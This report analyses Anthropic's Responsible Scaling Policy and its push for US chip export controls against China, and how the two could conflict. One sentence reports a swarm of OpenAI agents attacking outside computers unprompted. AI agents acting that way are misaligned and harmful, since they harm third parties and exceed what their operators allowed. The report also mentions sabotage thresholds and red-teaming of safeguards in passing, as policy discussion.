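# Anthropic's case for US leadership over China in AI and its commitments to cautious scaling

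## What Anthropic promised on safety and what it asks for on China

Anthropic is an American company that builds AI models and sells access to them under the name Claude. Its founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with their own ideas about how to develop AI. About five years later, in November 2026, they took the company public in the largest stock offering on record (ABC News, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must legally weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a former biologist who moved into AI in 2014.

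Anthropic holds two public positions that many people find hard to reconcile. It says it will hold back an AI model it cannot make safe. It also tells governments that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China in AI, and that Washington should keep China from getting the best AI chips. On its policy page, the company offers its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of openness about risk and, within a few paragraphs, asks for "strict export controls on advanced chips".

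### The promise to hold back

Anthropic first published the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a "voluntary framework". The original design is a set of if-then rules. Anthropic describes in advance an ability that would make a model dangerous (a capability threshold) and the protections it would then need (the required safeguards). Staff then test new models for the ability. If a model has it, or if staff cannot make a good case that the model falls well short, the safeguards must be in place before the company continues.

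A model reaches Anthropic's weapons threshold if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic then applies filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers, exempts only trusted users from them, pays outsiders to look for ways around them, and tightens security against theft of the model. It calls these safeguards ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. The name echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs, and higher numbers mean stricter protection. The label originally covered models as well as safeguards, but since October 2024 it has covered only the safeguards.

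Under the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. This commitment gave the scheme its force, and the 2024 revision kept it. It is what most people mean when they say that Anthropic promised to slow down.

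Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current text is softer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. A third concerns AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that the systems could carry out serious sabotage. The last concerns AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research, above all research on AI. For each threshold, the policy lists separately what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do and what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still uses safety levels to name the protections on existing models. For future models, it has dropped fixed lists of controls and asks developers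 for a strong argument that the danger is contained.

The duty to delay now also depends on other developers. Anthropic commits to delay its most capable models as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor who has one, or soon will, can show that the danger is contained. A careless rival at or near the same level therefore lifts the duty. This report calls passages that work this way rival clauses. Outside those two cases, Anthropic commits only to "strongly consider" a pause. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

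If one company holds back its models, people still face the risks from other companies' models. Anthropic's answer is to influence those companies through what Amodei calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and that they come under pressure to match practices that attract recruits and customers. For example, when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Amodei insists that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

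Amodei concedes that trying to influence other companies by example creates an awkward incentive. Anthropic has more influence when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field. The method also has a geographical limit. It works on firms that compete with Anthropic for the same staff and customers, so it should reach OpenAI or Google more easily than a laboratory in Hangzhou. That may be part of the reason Anthropic's policy on China relies much less on example and much more on restricting access to chips.

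### Chips and the rules on selling them

Training a leading AI model requires a huge number of calculations on thousands of specialised chips, and answering users' questions afterwards requires more. Researchers also need this computing capacity, known as "compute", to test new ideas, so a laboratory short of chips runs fewer experiments and finds fewer improvements. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best of these chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company's fullest statement on China, cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main chip designer, would produce only 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026. Because chips are physical goods with few suppliers, a government has a better chance of stopping them at a border than it does with talent or data.

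The means is export controls, which let the government refuse companies the licence they need to sell certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, handles licences for AI chips and the machines that make them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, American policy before 2018 let firms all along the semiconductor supply chain sell a range of products and services in China.

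That changed in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI models, and of the equipment for making them. Later rounds covered more kinds of chips and equipment, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. In its last days, in January 2025, the administration extended the controls worldwide with the "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers: close allies with few restrictions, adversaries with strict ones, and most of the world in between. Buyers in the middle tier could get the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without permission. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic backed the rule and asked for that allowance to be reduced. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May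 2025, just before most of it was due to take effect.

In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit within US export limits, then allowed them again three months later, as Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes. In December 2025 President Trump permitted sales of the far stronger H200, Nvidia's second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips were to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

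US permission to sell the H200 to China led to few exports at first. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the chip to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deliveries also needed Beijing's approval. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Beijing had approved the first ones, to ByteDance and Tencent. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the third quarter. The company stopped shipping them in November. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) presents the halt as Nvidia's own decision, since Washington had approved the sales.

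In the same week, BIS (2026) announced an interim rule to bring controls on remote access to chips into line with those on physical shipments. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which was possible because the existing controls covered chip sales but not remote use. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Sellers also need new licences for advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with pending sales have 90 days to obtain the licences.

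In late 2026 the most advanced American chips remain off limits to China. The US has approved the H200 for sale there, but no one is selling it, and Chinese access to rented chips is narrower on paper. The present policy is not settled, and Congress is considering tougher bills. When Trump was asked why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict a company suspected of diverting chips to China, he suggested that the commerce secretary may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Any lead based on these controls therefore depends partly on the state of a trade truce.

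Two other terms recur in the dispute because both bear on how a follower can catch up without the best chips. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which gives it much of the other model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Many developers distil their own models, but Anthropic calls it a "distillation attack" when a rival distils Anthropic's models at scale through accounts that break its terms. An open-weight model's developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run the model on their own machines or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

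### Where the two positions could collide

Anthropic has committed to slowing down its own work when a model is dangerous. It also wants the United States not to let China get ahead, but it can only urge governments to act on that. If Anthropic alone stopped work for a few months, OpenAI and Google would carry on, and the American lead over China might hardly change. The two commitments are harder to reconcile when every model above a certain capability poses the same danger, because all the careful American laboratories should then stop at once.

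People who say the positions conflict may mean any of three things, and answering one does not answer the others. Later sections test each.

The two commitments would conflict logically if there were a situation in which nobody could keep both. Whether such a situation exists depends on how long the safety work takes. If American laboratories are seven months ahead of Chinese ones and need four months to make a new model safe, they can stop, do the work and still be ahead. If they need a year, they must either release a dangerous model or fall behind, unless something slows the Chinese laboratories in the meantime. Slack is the part of a lead that laboratories can use for this work. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that the American lead was "at least several months", and argued that tighter controls could extend it to between 12 and 24 months.

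Amodei makes both commitments in a single sentence, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Strictly, these are compatible, since stopping at home while preventing China from going ahead would satisfy both. But that would require effective chip controls or an agreement with Beijing. Without either, the commitments could conflict, and Amodei does not say there which would take priority.

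Two commitments can also be consistent in principle and still conflict when somebody has to decide under pressure whether a particular model is dangerous enough to hold back. That decision depends heavily on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the policy's threshold for AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Under the current policy the chief executive and one designated officer make the final call on whether a risk assessment is adequate, although the board and an oversight trust must also approve if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. A close rival gives everyone in that process a reason to interpret doubtful evidence in favour of release. Anthropic itself warns that a neck-and-neck race would push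 companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures, and concludes that the gap should be wider. The same premise would also support the conclusion that the companies should talk less about the race. Anthropic's commitment to caution has to be judged by its conduct, and the November pause counts in its favour.

Anthropic could also keep its safety promise to the letter and still make the world more dangerous, if its campaign for an American lead persuaded Chinese leaders to hurry. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less safe. US export controls on chips are an early and disputed case. CSIS judges that the controls have "clearly accelerated" China's long-standing drive to make its own chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing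 heavily in that drive years before the controls began, and that there is little evidence it will threaten the American lead. Both could be right, since a country can try much harder and still stay behind. But if China is trying harder, it also has less reason to slow down when its own models look dangerous.

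## Why Anthropic says democracies must lead

Amodei agrees that a race with China is dangerous, but he wants the United States to stay ahead because he thinks the world would be worse off if the Chinese government had the most capable AI. He and his colleagues have argued this since October 2024 in essays, an op-ed, Senate testimony and a policy paper. Their reasons have changed little, but their stated goal has ranged from a temporary advantage to outright dominance.

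### The entente strategy and what followed

Amodei proposed the entente strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay mostly about AI's potential benefits. A coalition of democracies would secure its own chip supply, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. The carrot was a share of AI's benefits for countries that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s programme in which the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would be better off taking the same bargain and "give up competing with democracies". Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and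 liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the plan in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) and calls it a "suicide race".

In January 2025 Amodei took the case to the incoming Trump administration in a Wall Street Journal op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025) argues that gains in AI compound, so whoever advances most in the next four years will be stronger for decades. If America succeeds, AI could "extend American military pre-eminence". If it fails, China could overtake it economically and militarily, and free societies would lose the chance to set the norms for using AI. The op-ed does not mention China eventually joining the bargain. The incentive for other countries has become a condition of sale. Those that China might use to get round the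 controls can buy American chips only if their data centres meet security standards and do not help China's AI efforts. Only one sentence addresses the dangers of AI itself, asking the administration to assess threats to national security.

Amodei was more conciliatory a month later, in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. He said he was worried about "a form of government" and would see the matter differently if China had liberalised. He did not think crushing America's adversaries would work. He said American companies could let Chinese customers use their models for drug research or energy while refusing to help with weapons. In the long run the world would need some kind of international governance of AI, and he thought the talks would go better if the United States held them from a position of strength.

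In September 2025 Anthropic, which already barred users in China, also stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based. Tarun Chhabra (2025), its head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* that no other leading AI company had gone so far.

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* again offered countries an incentive to join a democratic coalition. Members would share chips, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until it covered the whole world. An authoritarian government could join in principle, but it would have to give up the tools of control that Amodei expects AI to make so effective, and for the Chinese Communist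 Party (CCP) that comes close to giving up its current way of governing.

### Two scenarios and four fronts

In its May 2026 paper, *2028*, Anthropic describes two possible futures. It expects that by 2028 there will be something like what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

In the scenario Anthropic wants, the US government has tightened its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the gap growing. When an American company releases a much more capable model, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese firms sell theirs only to a few autocracies. American defenders have used AI to make it harder for Chinese hackers to break into government and company networks. The lead attracts allies and talented researchers,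 who extend it, and gives the US leverage over China in talks on AI governance and trade.

In the other scenario, Chinese laboratories trail by only a few months, thanks to smuggled and rented chips and distillation. Their models are slightly weaker, but Beijing has deployed them faster across the economy and the army. Chinese military hackers have got further into critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, and sell models that are cheap and good enough.

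Anthropic introduces this second future as one where China catches up with and even overtakes America, but in the scenario itself American models remain the best. The bad outcome is roughly the same gap that Anthropic estimated for May 2026, at a time when the models are far more powerful. Anthropic therefore wants America to do much more than stay ahead.

The paper divides the competition into four fronts. Intelligence, meaning who builds the most capable models, matters most in Anthropic's view because it drives the others. Domestic adoption is how well a country uses AI in its economy and government, and global distribution is whose chips and models the rest of the world uses. A country with slightly worse models could still come out ahead on those two. The last front, resilience, is the ability to stay politically stable while AI upends the economy. Chhabra had described the first three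 to the Senate five months earlier. Resilience is new, and Anthropic says the paper will not focus on it. This is unfortunate because rapid domestic adoption could strain that stability.

Anthropic objects to calling the competition a "race" because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It prefers "ongoing contest for advantage". It then describes the pursuit of AI leadership as largely "a race for compute", and closes by supporting those who want democracies to be "winning in 2028".

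The inconsistency affects how long the United States would need to stay ahead. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes something very like a finish line. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leader might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up, and Amodei wants to ensure that no authoritarian country gets there first. If he is right, a few months could decide the outcome. But if the contest never ends, the United States has to keep its lead indefinitely, and it is hard to say when it could safely slow down.

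### The argument, step by step

Put together, the texts make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI will shift power between states, and from citizens to whoever governs them.
2. The political system in which the best AI is built will shape the rules for its use.
3. The CCP is the authoritarian government best placed to build such AI and misuse it.
4. The world is therefore safer if democracies lead.

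Amodei argues that AI could upset the balance of power between states. A government with 100 million AI geniuses could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and other tasks. A country without such AI, or even one three years behind, might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Amodei suggests that nuclear weapons might not protect it, because AI could find hidden submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches, or because a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never produce a clear moment to retaliate. He admits that all of this may prove infeasible but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

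The argument about citizens is that AI could help dictators control them. Dictators now rely on people to carry out their orders, but armed drones would carry out even the orders that people refuse. AI could also read a whole country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, or try to change each person's opinions over years of conversation.

Anthropic's argument is weakest where it moves from better models to power over other countries. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when factories, energy, minerals and logistics also matter. Chhabra's testimony gives him some support, putting China's manufacturing and defence base at more than twice the size of America's and its shipbuilding capacity at more than 200 times America's.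 Chhabra concludes that America must adopt AI faster to make up the difference, but one could equally conclude that a lead in models matters less to military power than Anthropic supposes.

Anthropic argues that where AI is developed shapes the rules that govern it, mainly because governments will impose their own values on technology built under their authority. Its case against the CCP is more concrete. Amodei ranks the CCP first among the actors he fears because China is second in AI and combines an autocratic government with a high-tech surveillance state. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where state security agencies have used facial recognition and mass data collection against ethnic minorities, and to the Chinese military's purchases of commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles.

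*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* (2026), an essay in the magazine Current Affairs, objects that a government can be autocratic at home without threatening other countries, and that the right question is whether China is aggressive. Anthropic's accusations that Beijing hacks foreign companies and governments and exports surveillance tools to other autocrats partly answer this objection. Amodei's deeper answer is that permanent repression would be terrible even if China never attacked anyone, and that the Chinese people would be its main victims. This is a reason to care about repression inside China, but it gives less support to the claim that an American lead would prevent it.

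### Leading, dominating and not losing

"Staying ahead" can mean several things. A democracy avoids losing if no authoritarian state gets far enough ahead to coerce it, which might require only rough parity. It leads if its models are some number of months ahead. It dominates if its lead is large enough to let it dictate terms.

Amodei thinks parity would not last. In a January 2025 essay quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025), he contrasted a "bipolar" world, where both the United States and China have millions of chips, with an at least temporarily "unipolar" one, where only the United States and its allies do. He argued that even with equal AI, China could direct more talent and money to military uses and draw on its larger industrial base. This is a serious argument for a lead in AI specifically, because America would need better models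 to offset its weaker manufacturing.

Anthropic has often asked for more than that. Chhabra accused the CCP of seeking "run-the-table dominance", then offered senators four recommendations to "maintain and extend American dominance in AI". The 2028 paper calls for a "safe, near-term lead" in one place and a "commanding" one in others. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wants a coalition strong enough to contain autocracies and limit their abuses.

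How large a lead the argument supports depends on the harm to be prevented. A modest lead, or perhaps even parity, might be enough to deter an attack. A lead of one or two years is not enough to stop the CCP from using AI to repress its own citizens, because even in Anthropic's good scenario China gets comparable models by 2029 or 2030. Amodei acknowledges the problem when he writes that several powers could balance one another while each represses its own people. Only dominance, or a bargain that Beijing had reason to accept, would stop that. Yet he told ChinaTalk in 2025 that a gap of more than two years was not feasible. Two years may matter more now that progress is faster, but a lead of that size still only delays Chinese repression. It also gives Beijing a reason to fear what Washington will do in the meantime.

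### Two tests of the democratic premise

The conclusion that a democratic lead is safer assumes that democracies will use AI better, which Amodei does not take for granted. He ranks democracies with strong AI second among the actors he fears, ahead of other governments and of AI companies, including his own. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence agencies on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might use them to get round these safeguards. Amodei therefore wants democracies to use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and urges great caution with fully autonomous weapons, which might let a handful of people command an army.

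The US government tested those limits within weeks. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said publicly on 26 February that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble a picture of someone's life from data the government can buy. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but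 in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

Defenders of Anthropic's argument can point out that the company publicly refused its own country's military and got a hearing in court. It is hard to imagine a Chinese laboratory doing either. But the US government had asked for freedom to do things that Amodei associates with autocracy, and it punished Anthropic for refusing. A single company's refusal also has limited effect, because a customer with several suppliers can go to another one. In December, Chhabra had urged senators to bring the best models of every leading American laboratory into the Pentagon.

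The second test came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls, the tool that Anthropic wants Washington to use against China, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode and concludes that the United States now licenses AI models in practice, although a June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

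In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, Amodei had proposed a similar power that would let the government block models that present unacceptable risks. His conditions were that qualified outsiders would test the models first, the power would cover only four named dangers, and there would be protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Commerce used trade law instead. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). That makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether officials apply the same standard to every company. In China, a Fudan University analysis used the later American measures to examine how far AI companies' safety claims differ from their concrete interests.

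The withdrawal is good evidence for one of Anthropic's premises, that a government has a strong hold over AI built on its territory. Washington showed that it could take a leading model off the market, and some people who worry about AI will be glad that it can. But the order came from an executive agency using powers that Congress wrote for trade, and elections alone do not make such a power accountable. Both cases suggest that Anthropic should replace "democracies" with a narrower premise, that a lead is safer with a government that courts, legislators and the public can check. Amodei says nearly this when he proposes new limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The 2028 paper, which treats democratic leadership as the goal, says much less about such checks.

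### Tegmark's objection

Tegmark's objection would stand even if Anthropic were right about the Chinese government and the American one behaved perfectly. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and argues that companies are closer to building it than to controlling it. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if neither side can control what it builds, both lose as soon as either succeeds. He adds that an American push to scale quickly would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety. Bauschard raises a similar doubt about Anthropic's first premise, asking why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

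Tegmark proposes that countries pursue "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and use for particular goals, such as medical research or driving. Governments would set binding safety standards, as they do for drugs and aircraft. Nobody could deploy AGI, or develop potentially uncontrollable versions of it, without quantitative evidence of safety. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, then press other countries to follow.

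Amodei rejects the idea that disaster is the default outcome. In his November 2026 essay, he argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, test and hold back their models. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the arguments for catastrophic danger worried him but were nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers give up the technology, and that people who want a pause should make producing better evidence their "number one task". In the meantime, he wanted to widen the US lead by holding China back, because speeding up at home leaves less time to be careful. This partly answers Tegmark's complaint that the strategy centers on "scaling quickly", but Amodei also said that the United States would need "some amount of acceleration".

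By September 2026 Amodei had moved some way towards Tegmark's view of the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that AI's growing role in building its successors could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems", and says developers should pursue it very carefully, "if at all". He was also alarmed by an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers without being asked to. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time to make AI reliably do what its developers intend. He still opposes a halt and wants to keep the American lead while slowing down.

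One commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that the real disagreement is about whether losing control of AI is more likely than living under permanent authoritarian rule. That seems right. If losing control is nearly certain, an American lead helps only if America uses it to stop. But if careful developers can probably keep control, and careless or repressive ones may not try, there is good reason to care who leads. Tegmark's plan also requires Beijing to adopt strict standards and enforce them on its own companies, while Amodei's requires American companies and officials to be willing to use a lead to proceed cautiously once they have it.

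## Export controls: how they are meant to work and what Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories are short of chips, but not of talent, data or electricity, and its policy on China aims mostly to prolong that shortage. Whether this could give American laboratories more time for safety work depends on how many months the shortage delays Chinese laboratories, which is much harder to estimate than the shortage itself.

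### How a shortage of chips slows a laboratory

A laboratory with fewer chips has to train smaller models or train them for less time. Developers have found that, all else equal, a model's scores on many kinds of test rise smoothly with the amount of computing used to train it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei gives an invented example in which a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. On those numbers, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's budget would have a model that solves 20 percentage points fewer of the tasks.

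Fewer chips also mean fewer experiments, which slows software progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. By this formula, a laboratory with the same staff as its rival but one eleventh of the compute would progress at about a third of the pace. The exponents are rough, but it makes sense that the slowdown is less than elevenfold, since researchers who are short of chips can still choose their experiments more carefully.

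That protection weakens as AI models do more of the research, because those models also need chips. If research labour shrank in proportion to compute, then under the same formula the laboratory with less compute would progress at one eleventh of its rival's pace. Anthropic relies on this effect in its *2028* paper when it argues that an advantage in compute leads to an advantage in algorithms (the methods for building and training models) and then to a durable lead.

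Finally, a laboratory needs chips to run a model after training it. Reasoning models need a lot of computing for each question because they work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A Chinese company might train an excellent model and still lack the chips to offer it to hundreds of millions of people, or to run the millions of copies that Amodei's "country of geniuses" would require. Chips would matter even if China stole a finished American model, because it might not have enough of them to compete using that model. One participant in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, expects China to commit such a theft.

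These effects build up across a country's whole AI industry and may not stop any particular project. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* argues that the controls limit China's total training resources, so one impressive Chinese model does not prove that they have failed.

### Amodei's answer to DeepSeek

A model from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory then less than two years old, prompted this argument. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported training V3, a model close to the American frontier, for under $6 million. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts that the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025, and that within a week DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. The chip controls seemed pointless if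 a Chinese company could build such models cheaply on limited hardware.

Amodei's reply, published at the end of that month, starts from the scaling pattern described above and adds that researchers keep finding ways to get the same result for less money. A method that doubles efficiency would let a company reach 40% on his imaginary coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million. In 2020 his team estimated that such improvements raised efficiency by a factor of about 1.68 a year, and by 2025 he guessed the factor was about four. Occasionally developers also find a new kind of training to scale up. In 2024 that was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to teach it to reason through problems. Companies were still spending so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains. For a while, several companies could therefore make a good reasoning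 model if they had a strong base model, so Amodei found V3 much more impressive than R1.

Amodei then estimated what V3 should have cost. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 9 to 12 months before he wrote. If costs fall fourfold a year, an equally good model should by then have been three or four times cheaper to train. He judged V3 to be worse by about a factor of two on the cost curve, so it would have been normal for V3 to cost roughly an eighth as much as Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, that implies a little under $4 million for V3, and DeepSeek's reported figure was higher. He concluded that DeepSeek had made a model close to American ones "7-10 months older" for a good deal less money, but that the savings were far smaller than people were claiming.

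The $6 million was also only part of the cost. Gregory Allen explains in his *Written Testimony* to the House science committee that it covers the final pretraining run, priced at $2 per chip-hour, and excludes the hundreds of earlier experiments. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. He guesses that this was within a factor of two or three of what the big American laboratories had.

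Amodei argued that companies spend the savings from cheaper training on building smarter models, because those models are worth so much. Cheaper training therefore does not reduce their need for chips. He expected AI that beats almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. In his view, American companies would have those chips, and only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting them too. He concluded that the controls were "even more existentially important" than they had been a week earlier.

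The first half of that reply is convincing, but the argument about costs doesn't fully support the conclusion. On Amodei's own curve, a method that doubles everyone's efficiency raises both sides equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Cheaper training is therefore not a reason to lift or tighten the controls. The better argument for tightening them is that DeepSeek's engineers had shown how well they could use the chips if they got them.

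Amodei also had to explain how DeepSeek got 50,000 chips. Some were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 controls and which DeepSeek probably bought before the US banned them in October 2023. Others were H20s, which were still legal. Any H100s must have been smuggled. He took this mix as a sign that the controls were working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have bought only the best chips. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) also blamed gaps in the rules and argued for restricting the H20.

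### Anthropic's requests to Washington

In its March 2025 recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan, Anthropic asked the government to control exports of the H20 chip and to require countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements before hosting very large clusters of American chips. It also asked for more enforcement funding and a lower limit on the chips that buyers in middle-tier countries could get without a licence.

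Anthropic argued for a lower limit in its April comments on the diffusion rule. The existing allowance of about 1,700 H100s was too small to train a leading model, since those chips would need four or five years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, which is large by 2025 standards. Anthropic was worried about smugglers who made many purchases just under the limit. It said Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries, and mentioned smugglers who had hidden processors in a prosthetic baby bump or packed them with live lobsters, stories that Nvidia publicly ridiculed. Anthropic also suggested that middle-tier countries with secure data centres be allowed more chips through agreements between governments.

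Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June 2025. By the time he sent written answers to members' questions in September, the Trump administration had allowed H20 sales again. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) objected to the sales mainly because of the chip's memory. The H20 is weak at training, but its fast memory, of a kind that China could not otherwise import, makes it good at running models. He cited an estimate that it runs them about 20% faster than the H100, which the US did not allow China to buy, and about twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s in the first quarter of 2025. Clark also supported a $303 million budget for BIS, which he said would need the resources to verify future agreements as well as to enforce the controls. If the two countries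 agreed to a pause, the officials who track chips for export controls could help check whether both were keeping to it.

After Trump permitted sales of the much stronger H200 in December 2025, Amodei spoke more harshly. At Davos the next month, he compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued against selling the Chinese Communist Party any chips, chipmaking tools or data centres.

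By May 2026 Anthropic was mostly asking Washington to close loopholes. The *2028* paper names smuggled chips, access to American chips in foreign data centres, and gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, including its servicing and maintenance. It also asks the government to act against distillation and to promote American AI hardware and models abroad. The last request is in slight tension with the others, because selling more American chips around the world gives officials more places to watch.

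Anthropic has also backed three bills, none of which is yet law:

- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, and sellers to report any that they learned had been diverted.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let congressional committees review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as Congress reviews major arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026.
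- The MATCH Act would press allies that make chipmaking equipment, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt limits as strict as America's, and would extend American rules to their companies if they refused.

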